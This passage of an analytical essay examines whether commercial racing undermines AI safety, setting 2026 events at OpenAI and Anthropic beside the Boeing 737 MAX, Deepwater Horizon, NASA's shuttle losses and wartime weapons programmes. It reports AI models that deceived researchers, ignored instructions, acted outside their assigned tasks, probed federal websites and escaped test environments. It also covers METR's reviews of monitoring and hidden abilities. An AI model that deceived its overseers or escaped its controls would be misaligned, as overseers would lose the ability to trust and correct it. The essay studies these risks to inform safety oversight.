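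The pause also did not delay the product that was nearly ready. Altman said at the time that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the delay would affect later ones. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement. OpenAI gave up some future progress, which was a real sacrifice but a much smaller one than holding back a finished model.

In late September the company stopped again. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its latest models hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer, in which its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites. OpenAI was now reacting within hours, whereas months earlier it had brushed aside the two employees. This change is consistent with honest misjudgement followed by learning,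 but also with a company that acts once the public is watching. A pause prompted by a warning that had stayed inside the company would be better evidence of caution, but outsiders would be less likely to hear of it.

### Models kept off the market

OpenAI also cancelled a model that month, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026). GPT-6.1 Astra was planned for October and was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. In internal tests, however, it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks.

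Cancelling the model was clearly the safer choice, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI would put safety ahead of profit. A business that buys an AI agent would soon notice if the agent ignored instructions and opened applications without permission. Tsoy's customers would pay to avoid these faults, so a company that cared only about sales might have cancelled the model too. A harder test is whether OpenAI would cancel a model that pleases every customer but is dangerous to someone else.

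Anthropic finished the first version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and, by its own account, held it back for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won the mass market. Claude came out the following March. TIME later suggested that the decision might have cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Nobody had reported a fault in Claude that would have driven customers away, so caution is a better explanation here than it is for GPT-6.1 Astra. Still, Anthropic's account is self-flattering, and the company was then small, with little experience of selling anything. The delay also didn't prevent the race, and every developer may have concluded from it that waiting lets a competitor take the market.

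In April 2026, Anthropic released another model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and the limited release was meant to let those organisations repair their systems first. In this case the danger did fall mainly on outsiders, and an unrestricted release would presumably have earned more. A shortage of chips could instead explain the restrictions, because a very large model is expensive to run for millions of users. If Anthropic had kept the restrictions after getting plenty of chips, that explanation would fail.

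*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies now have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Withholding a model loses the company sales, but the company can still use the model to speed up its own research. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. A delay like that is stronger evidence that a company will make sacrifices for safety than a withheld release is, because it slows the research itself.

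### What insiders say

Some of the strongest criticism comes from people who could profit from going faster. Axios reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic because he did not want to contribute to a race with OpenAI. He wrote that neither company "is acting responsibly".

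Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon while staying at the company. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Coxon and Hubinger agree about the danger but disagree about the company's conduct, so the question between them is whether an organisation can be responsible while taking part in a race it believes to be this dangerous.

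By November the worry had spread well beyond a few well-known researchers. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees also feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

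Employees' fears about what executives will do are predictions, and employees who talk to reporters are probably more worried than those who don't. But these people see the tests and the deadlines, and many would lose money if their company slowed down. They also give different reasons for concern. Pachocki describes a technical problem that no company has solved, while Coxon describes a race. The employees who talked to Mills feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. All of them could be right, since an unsolved technical problem is more dangerous when several companies are rushing ahead without solving it.

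### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers can check some of this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that expected harm from misalignment in its models was low. It also listed ways the company might be wrong, for instance if the models had stronger hidden abilities than the company believed. METR reviewed that part of the report in October.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause one, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that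 Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

This matters for an intelligence explosion because limited capability is the one protection that companies remove by succeeding at improving their models. Each improvement weakens METR's reason for agreeing, and better safeguards may not be ready in time to replace that protection.

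Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it cut nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. This counts in Anthropic's favour, since a company concerned only with its image would not have let such a review appear shortly before selling shares to the public. The gaps in the report itself may not be due to dishonesty, because nobody knows how to prove that a capable model has no hidden aims.

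In November, METR's next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report. When a company both sets a threshold and decides whether it has crossed it, a doubtful case can easily be decided in its favor without anyone acting in bad faith.

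This time Anthropic did redact most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the ground that publishing it could help competitors. A company would give that reason whether it wanted to protect its lead or sincerely wanted to slow the race. One test would be whether Anthropic shows the same evidence to a government body that keeps it confidential. Another would be whether it also cuts embarrassing details of no use to a competitor.

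### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Contact with METR also played a part in a dispute at OpenAI. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

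The researchers rejected this. Korbak had heard that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The letter also warned that how OpenAI talked about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly.

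The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have enforced a reasonable rule, since even well-meaning researchers can leak secrets that help a competitor or a hacker. Or it may have used the rule against people who had become inconvenient. The investigation's findings and METR's record of what Korbak told it would help show which. It would also help to know how OpenAI treated other employees. If it only warned people for similar breaches unrelated to safety, the researchers' account would become much more likely.

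Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the case shows that commercial secrecy conflicts with sharing safety research. Employees can be fired for sharing too much, but not for sharing too little.

### Lobbying against audits

Companies have also spent money to avoid outside checks. In 2024 a California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to hire independent auditors every year. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that it would slow innovation and that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes that would weaken the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, got many of them, and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill.

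Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has criticised OpenAI's campaigns against mandatory audits and gave Massachusetts as one example. In a post that Axios quotes, he complained that technology companies have long had a habit of "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Bores is not a neutral witness, because Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state rules on AI, chose him as its first target. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave that group $25 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

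Companies have been more willing to accept audits that nobody can enforce. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a single page that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. President Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only a start.

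A legally required audit would take away some of OpenAI's control over what outsiders learn and when it can release a model. That explains its opposition better than the cost does, because even a very thorough audit would be cheap for a company that loses $12 billion in a quarter. Such control is valuable in a race, but also to a company that only wants to avoid embarrassment. OpenAI's objection to a patchwork of state laws may be sincere, and its response to a federal law with equally strong audits would help show whether it is. Auditors with legal powers could also ask for the emails about deadlines and the records of who got the chips, on which most of the other judgements here depend.

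## What do disasters in other industries show about profit and safety?

The emails that would explain why an AI company took a risk usually stay private, but official investigators can demand such emails after a plane crash or an oil spill. Their reports on Boeing and BP describe people who cut corners under commercial pressure, often without realising how much danger they were creating. Reports on NASA, which has no shareholders, describe much the same behaviour. Statistical studies of airlines, nuclear plants and other industries suggest that wanting a profit is less dangerous in itself than being short of money, trying to meet a target or having nobody independent to answer to.

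### Boeing's race with Airbus

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a passenger jet whose new engines were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. Boeing was planning a completely new aircraft. The following spring, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned Boeing's chief executive that it was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. Boeing dropped its plan and decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. One industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new plane.

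*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that the new engines were too large to hang where the old ones had been, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. This made the nose tend to rise in some conditions, which can make a plane stall. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically if a sensor showed that it was too high. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one.

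Boeing also wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the new one without training in a simulator, which takes airlines time and money. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and could buy 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and almost $400 million. In 2013 Boeing managers turned down an engineer's proposal for a computed check on the plane's speed readings, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training.

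The same goal affected what Boeing told the FAA and pilots. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS switched on by mistake in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The following June, Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016, Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the change. (The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.)

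On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia made the flight-control software, MCAS, push the nose down more than 20 times, until the plane crashed into the sea and killed all 189 people on board. In December the FAA estimated that the fleet might have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed another 157 people, for a total of 346.

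Some of the evidence directly suggests a profit motive. Ed Pierson, a supervisor at Boeing's factory, told a senior manager in 2018 that the armed forces would stop production if they saw similar safety problems. Pierson said the manager replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Other evidence suggests that decision-makers lacked important information. The chief project engineer, who approved the more powerful version of MCAS, told investigators he had not known that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had failed to counter it. If so, he could not have weighed those dangers against profit when he approved it. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Boeing and the FAA maintained that the plane had met the regulations. Boeing had no legal duty to share the simulator result.

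These decisions were bad for Boeing's shareholders. By January 2020 the crashes had cost the company nearly $19 billion, almost fifty times the largest discount it could have owed Southwest. Avoiding simulator training also made the plane attractive to other airlines, so avoiding it was worth more than that discount, but hardly fifty times more. A company can therefore take a reckless risk even when it would have to pay most of the resulting costs itself. The losses came years later, whereas the managers had a schedule to meet. They kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and after the first flight Boeing rewarded the chief project engineer with stock for keeping to the schedule.

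### The decisions that saved time at Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died and more than four million barrels of oil flowed into the sea, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement. The project was about six weeks behind schedule and $58 million over budget.

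The crew was closing the well temporarily so that another rig could produce the oil later. The cement at the bottom failed to hold back the oil and gas. To test it, the crew lowered the pressure inside the well and watched for anything flowing in. The readings repeatedly showed that something was flowing in, but the men on the rig assumed that the well could not be leaking and looked for other explanations until they found one they could believe.

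In its final report, the commission listed nine decisions that had increased the risk. In every case, a less risky alternative was available.

| Decision | Did it save time? | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Not waiting for more of the preferred devices for centring the pipe in the well | Yes | BP |
| Not waiting for tests of the cement's stability, or not redesigning it | Yes | Halliburton, perhaps BP |
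| Not measuring the quality of the finished cement | Yes | BP |
| Pumping leftover materials into the well to avoid having to dispose of them | Yes | BP |
| Not installing extra barriers | Yes | BP |
| Not investigating the troubling pressure test further | Yes | BP, perhaps Transocean |
| Doing several jobs at once and bypassing the tanks used to monitor flow | Yes | Transocean, perhaps BP |
| Removing heavy drilling mud before setting a second cement plug | Unclear | BP |
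| Setting that plug unusually deep | Unclear | BP, with the regulator's approval |

The commission could not say whether anyone had knowingly chosen a riskier option because it was cheaper. For example, BP used six of the devices that centre the pipe and help the cement spread evenly, although a late plan had called for 21. A BP manager had pointed out that flying the extra ones to the rig would not increase costs, so in this case the saving was mainly in time and trouble. Another employee wrote in an email, "who cares, it's done, end of story", and predicted that they would probably be fine.

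The commission acknowledged that there is nothing wrong with a faster method if it is equally safe, but BP's team had no formal way of checking whether it was. Without such a check, the commission warned, financial pressures would "systematically bias" decisions towards saving time and money. The day saved by a shortcut is obvious immediately, while the extra danger is uncertain and may never cause any harm. A team can therefore choose the riskier option repeatedly without anyone deciding to put money first. The commission's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) attributed all the technical failures to management and criticised BP for changing its plans up to the last minute.

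An earlier accident should have alerted the companies. Four months before the explosion, gas entered a well on another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, after a similar test had apparently succeeded. That crew closed the well in time, but Transocean lost 11 days of work and more than £5 million. The company wrote a presentation about the lessons and sent a warning to some of its North Sea rigs. Transocean itself said that neither reached the Deepwater Horizon.

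Government oversight was also weak. Regulations normally required the plug to be within 1,000 feet of the seabed. BP asked to set it 3,300 feet below the seabed, and an official approved the request in less than 90 minutes. The commission partly blamed industry, members of Congress and several administrations for the regulator's weakness, because they had resisted or failed to support stricter rules and more funding.

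### The same pressures at NASA

NASA lost two space shuttles, each with seven astronauts on board. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because hot gas had leaked past a rubber seal called an O-ring in one of its booster rockets. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003 because a piece of foam from its fuel tank had damaged its left wing during launch.

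The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She expected to find managers who had broken safety rules to keep to the schedule, but found that they had mostly followed the rules and believed the shuttle was safe. Over several years they had come to accept damage that the original design did not allow, a process Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance".

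The engineers originally expected no hot gas to damage the shuttle's O-rings. After the second flight, in 1981, they found that gas had eroded one. They studied the damage and concluded that the seal had enough material to spare, and the shuttle flew again. The next flights came back safely, so some erosion began to seem normal. When worse damage appeared, the engineers compared it with what earlier flights had survived instead of with the original standard of no damage. Each step was small and had a technical justification, but together the steps led NASA to accept a fault that could destroy the shuttle.

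The space shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last launch. The night before that launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The presidential commission that investigated found that NASA had in effect asked the company to prove the launch was unsafe, when it should have required proof that it was safe. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100.

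NASA could not make a profit, but it had promised frequent, routine flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recounts in *Report Volume I* how the rising number of launches shortened training and left the programme short of spare parts. Commercial motives may also have contributed to the loss of Challenger. Thiokol wanted to keep its contract, and NASA was launching satellites for private customers, a business that President Reagan ended after the accident.

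That explanation works less well for Columbia, where the pressure came from politicians' budgets and NASA's own ambitions. Foam had fallen off on most earlier flights for which there were pictures, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. When foam hit the wing this time, engineers worried, but managers decided it did not endanger the mission. NASA was under pressure to deliver a section of the International Space Station by February 2004, and its headquarters had sent staff a screen saver that counted down to the date. Over the previous decade, the shuttle programme had lost 40% of its purchasing power.

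Sally Ride, an astronaut who helped investigate both accidents, heard "echoes" of Challenger in Columbia, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. After Challenger, NASA redesigned the seal, replaced managers and set up a central safety office. But it did not follow the presidential commission's recommendation to give that office direct authority over safety throughout the agency. Public ownership had not prevented the Challenger accident, and a thorough public investigation did not permanently fix its causes. By 2003, schedule pressure had returned and safety staff were again failing to speak up.

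### What happens when nothing explodes

Studying only famous disasters can be misleading. Investigators know the project ended in disaster, so they look for shortcuts, and most large projects contain some. Crews on other rigs may make similar decisions every week without a blowout. Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report* quotes the oil spill commission's conclusion that the mistakes at Macondo called the whole industry's safety culture into doubt, but one well is a small sample of an industry. A fair test has to include organisations that had no disaster.

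In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose compared the accident rates of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their profits in the previous year. Airlines with lower profits went on to have more accidents, especially if they were small. Using the previous year's profits makes it less likely that the accidents caused the low profits. One plausible explanation is that an airline short of money postpones maintenance or training. Another is that poor managers are bad at both making money and preventing accidents, in which case extra money would not help much.

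In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel examined whether pressure to meet earnings forecasts leads to more workplace injuries. Stock market analysts make these forecasts for each company, and share prices often fall when a company misses them. Caskey and Ozel combined the forecasts with government records of injuries and illnesses at individual workplaces. If managers push staff harder to meet the forecast, injuries should be most common at companies that only just meet it, because companies that beat it easily did not need to push and those that missed it had less success in increasing profit.

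In the records, about one worker in 24 was injured or fell ill in a year at companies that just met or narrowly beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at other companies, a difference of about 12%. The companies that just met or narrowly beat it also had heavier workloads and spent unusually little on things managers could easily cut. The difference in injury rates was larger where unions were weak and where a company's insurance premiums depended less on its injury claims, so it seems to shrink when someone can object or when the company has to pay for the harm. The study can't prove that the target caused the injuries, but general greed or incompetence would not easily explain why injury rates were higher at companies that only just reached it.

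Nuclear power provides a test of the profit motive. Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power companies. Most of the sellers were already private, but regulators had set their prices to cover their costs. The new owners sold electricity at market prices and kept whatever they saved, so they had a much stronger reason to cut costs.

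*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Catherine Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at the others over the same years. The measures included fires, serious violations, workers' exposure to radiation and unplanned events that could lead to an accident. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved. An owner that sells electricity at market prices loses revenue every day its reactor is shut down, so it has a strong reason to prevent the faults that cause shutdowns.

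Hausman's result supports the argument that profit can make a business more careful, much as Tsoy's AI provider invests in safety because its clients will pay for it. But the study covers fairly common problems. No reactor in either group had a meltdown, so the data can't show directly whether the sales made one more or less likely. An owner also has less to gain from preventing a meltdown than the public does, because American law limits how much the owner would have to pay for one.

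In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared how well publicly and privately owned facilities complied with American laws on clean air and safe drinking water. Their data covered more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities. On average, the publicly owned ones broke the rules more often and were less likely to face penalties.

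| | Public owners compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals: breaking clean air rules | 9% more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals: high-priority violations | 20% more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals: fines for those violations | 20% less likely |
| Water utilities: violations of health standards | 14% more |
| Water utilities: failures to monitor the water | 29% more likely |
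| Water utilities: formal enforcement after a violation | 3% less likely |

Konisky and Teodoro think that public owners find it harder to pay for compliance, because they have to persuade voters or politicians to accept higher prices or taxes. Regulators also have less power over them. If a regulator fines a city's water utility, the city's residents pay, and the regulator can hardly close the utility down. The comparison may not have fully accounted for other differences between public and private plants, such as their age or the wealth of the area. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that an organisation becomes careful simply because it has no shareholders.

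### Profit, targets and oversight

None of this evidence shows that the pursuit of profit makes organisations less safe in general. Reactors did no worse when their owners had more to gain from cutting costs, and public utilities broke more rules than private ones. Rose's airlines were more dangerous when they earned too little. NASA's shrinking budget had a similar effect on the shuttle programme. If AI companies resemble the airlines, a company that is short of cash or falling behind may be more dangerous than a rich one with a comfortable lead. (Armstrong and colleagues' model also makes a comfortable lead safer, for a different reason.)

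The evidence against targets is stronger, because it comes from both statistics and accident inquiries. Boeing had a countdown clock, and NASA had a countdown screen saver. BP was weeks behind schedule, and the companies in Caskey and Ozel's study had an earnings target to meet by the end of the year. When a date or number is fixed, any precaution could make the organization miss it, and the person who asks for a delay has to justify it. Companies set many of these targets to please investors or beat a rival, so profit often contributes indirectly. But a government can create the same pressure by promising a launch date, and a private company with patient shareholders can avoid it.

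Oversight was weak in all four disasters because the people who were supposed to check the work depended on those who had to get it done. The FAA let Boeing employees certify parts of the plane on its behalf. At least four of them knew about the test pilot's ten seconds, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure. The official who approved BP's deep plug relied on BP's explanation of why it was necessary. At NASA, each space flight centre's safety staff reported to that centre's director.

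We can't tell from four failures how often good oversight succeeds, because its successes rarely lead to an inquiry. Passenger aviation is probably the best example of success. Airlines and manufacturers compete fiercely for profit, yet flying became much safer over the two decades before the MAX crashes. Strict certification, public accident reports and customers' fear of crashing all contributed. Profit and safety can therefore coexist for a long time, provided someone with no stake in the schedule can stop the work.

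### How well the comparison fits AI

Boeing, BP and NASA faced hazards that engineers understood, such as a stall, gas entering a well and a leaking booster. Boeing's own test pilot had found the fatal problem with MCAS six years before the first crash, and people under pressure ignored the test result even though it was marked "catastrophic". AI researchers can't yet test reliably for a model that hides its aims, so a warning is likely to be less clear and easier to dismiss.

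AI companies do have one advantage in that many of their leaders and staff openly discuss the possibility of a catastrophe. Boeing's managers apparently never imagined that MCAS could bring down two planes. OpenAI also responded more forcefully to the July 2026 breakout, in which nobody died, than Transocean did to its near miss in the North Sea. But such a response can fade, as it did with NASA's O-rings. Several AI companies have now had models escape from test environments without causing a catastrophe. If they accept the next escape because the last one turned out fine, they will repeat NASA's mistake. They could guard against this by comparing each new incident with a standard written down beforehand, and by making that standard hard to relax afterwards.

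Repeated trials usually make an industry safer, although they reveal less about rare disasters than people tend to think. Suppose each shuttle flight had the same chance p of ending in disaster. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then

(1 − p)^24.

This is above 5% for any p up to nearly 12%. So NASA's perfect record before Challenger was consistent with a risk thousands of times greater than the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. NASA lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, or about 1 in 57. AI companies can learn even less from a run of successes, because each new model is more capable than the last and may fail in new ways. During an intelligence explosion, the models would change even faster.

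The other industries could also stop and investigate after a disaster. NASA spent 32 months fixing the shuttle after Challenger, and regulators had grounded the 737 MAX for 18 months by the time the House committee published its report. During an intelligence explosion, an AI company that stopped for that long would fall far behind its rivals. After a catastrophe on the scale that concerns AI researchers, there might be nobody able to investigate.

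Finally, aviation and offshore drilling had regulators with the legal power to refuse approval, even if they used it badly. The FAA had to certify the 737 MAX before any airline could carry passengers in it, and BP needed permission for its cement plug. In the United States, no agency has to approve a frontier model before its developer uses it to help build the next one.

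## Do people race when there is no profit to be made?

NASA had no shareholders and still hurried, but it did have private contractors and, until the Challenger disaster, paying customers. Secret weapons programmes show the effect of rivalry without profit more clearly. Almost nobody got rich from the American atomic bomb project of the 1940s, and the Soviet Union had no private arms companies, yet both countries hurried and took serious risks. Governments have also stayed out of races they could have entered. This evidence suggests that most of the reasons for an AI race would remain if nobody could profit from it, but much of the funding would disappear.

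### The race against a German bomb

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might be possible and kept the idea secret for years. After German scientists split the uranium nucleus, he feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge American research. The Manhattan Project that followed cost 0.4% of US GDP in its most expensive year. The chemical company DuPont, which built the project's main plutonium plant, accepted a fee of one dollar.

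Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) recounts that Germany was not racing to build an atomic bomb. In June 1942 its leaders decided against a full-scale programme because they expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers for other weapons. American scientists' fear of a German bomb peaked at about the same time, just as the United States moved from research to production.

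According to the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter (FAS, 1994), British atomic scientists learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb. They made little effort to alert the Americans, who did not accept what they heard. In November 1944 the scientific head of an Allied mission searching for German nuclear work concluded that Germany had no serious programme. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, accepted this within weeks. In a comment on Wellerstein's *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012), the historian Stan Norris writes that Groves tried to limit who heard the news so that the scientists would keep working.

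### Why the work went on

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, had joined only to deter Hitler from using a bomb. He asked to leave at the end of 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up on building one. In *Rotblat Account*, he explains why others who had shared his motive stayed. Most often they wanted to find out whether the calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Most scientists, he thought, were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

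Wellerstein reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, thinks the British pushed Rotblat out because he had kept his Polish nationality and the Americans were uneasy about foreign scientists. The intelligence chief at the Los Alamos laboratory also made Rotblat keep his reason for leaving to himself, so his example could not persuade anyone else.

The people in charge of the Manhattan Project had their own reasons to continue. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes Groves's record of a conversation with the undersecretary of war in March 1945. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture" but would not remove the need to go ahead. Groves added that backing away from using the bomb would damage everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work.

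Reputation and momentum can't be the whole explanation, because the war with Japan continued and the Allies expected an invasion to kill huge numbers of people. The committee overseeing the project had favoured a Japanese fleet as the first target since May 1943, partly because the Germans might learn more than the Japanese from a bomb that failed to explode. People who had joined to stop Hitler were therefore building a weapon that their superiors already expected to use on Japan. Scientists whom Arjun Makhijani interviewed decades later had known nothing about the committee's preference.

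### Could a test ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing heat that would make more of them fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Teller and two colleagues later calculated that such a fire would always lose energy as radiation faster than it produced energy, so it would go out. Their report dates from 1946, a year after the first test, and still recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

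*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares this with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI judged that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own and, like the physicists, recommended further research. The two caveats are similar, but the physicists knew much more about their danger. They had a theory of how the fire could spread and a calculation showing that it would not, and many of them considered the matter settled long before the test. AI researchers have no comparable calculation of whether a model might escape control.

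Arthur Compton, who led the project's Chicago laboratory, reportedly said he would have stopped the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure.

Compton's limit of three in a million is still an interesting standard. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%. Even the low end is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. Amodei's figure covers the whole development of AI and Compton's covers only the bomb tests, but that difference in scope explains little of the gap.

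### Losing control of the decision

As the German threat faded, scientists in Chicago began to worry about a postwar arms race. Szilard tried to see Roosevelt, but Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945 without opening Einstein's letter of introduction. Szilard then met James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who thought the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to manage.

On 1 June a committee advising President Truman recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. On 11 June seven Chicago scientists proposed demonstrating it in an uninhabited place before any military use, but a panel of four leading scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, then supported the committee. Belfield writes that Szilard and about 70 colleagues signed a petition, but Byrnes kept it from reaching Truman.

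The government could not have built the bomb without these scientists, but once it had the bomb it could ignore them. Some AI researchers argue that careful people should join the race to influence how it ends. The Chicago scientists' experience suggests that such people should use their influence while the project still needs them.

### Accidents in the Soviet programmes

Stalin was right that a rival was ahead, because the United States had already used its bomb. At Mayak, in the Urals, prisoners and soldiers built a reactor and a plutonium plant in about three years. The planners paid little attention to the waste. At first the plant poured much of it into the Techa river, which villagers drank from, and later it stored the most radioactive liquid in tanks that needed constant cooling. One tank's cooling system failed and nobody repaired it. The liquid dried out, and on 29 September 1957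 the remaining salts exploded.

Akleyev and colleagues (2017), in *Consequences of the Radiation Accident at the Mayak Production Association in 1957*, report that about a tenth of the radioactive material released spread beyond the site. They found a raised risk of cancer among roughly 21,400 people who had lived in its path. Nobody can count the deaths directly, because these cancers look like any others. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation has estimated the population's combined dose at about 2,500 person-sieverts. A common rule of thumb is one fatal cancer for every 20 person-sieverts, which implies around 125 deaths spread over decades. The authorities moved more than 10,000 people away without telling many of them why, and did not publicly admit the accident until 1989.

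In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of more than a million people, and killed at least 66. Officials blamed contaminated meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) traced where the victims had been that month and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Farm animals had died further along the same line. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later gave a second-hand account in which workers removed a clogged filter and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it.

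Workers in any factory could forget a filter, whoever owned it. Rivalry explains why there was a weapons laboratory in the middle of a city, and secrecy made the outbreak harder to treat. Belfield argues that Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme, the largest in history, partly because they assumed the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. But President Nixon had announced the end of the American programme in 1969, so the Soviet Union was partly racing against a country that had dropped out. Nixon's decision also shows that a government can stop without waiting for its rival, at least when it has other weapons to rely on.

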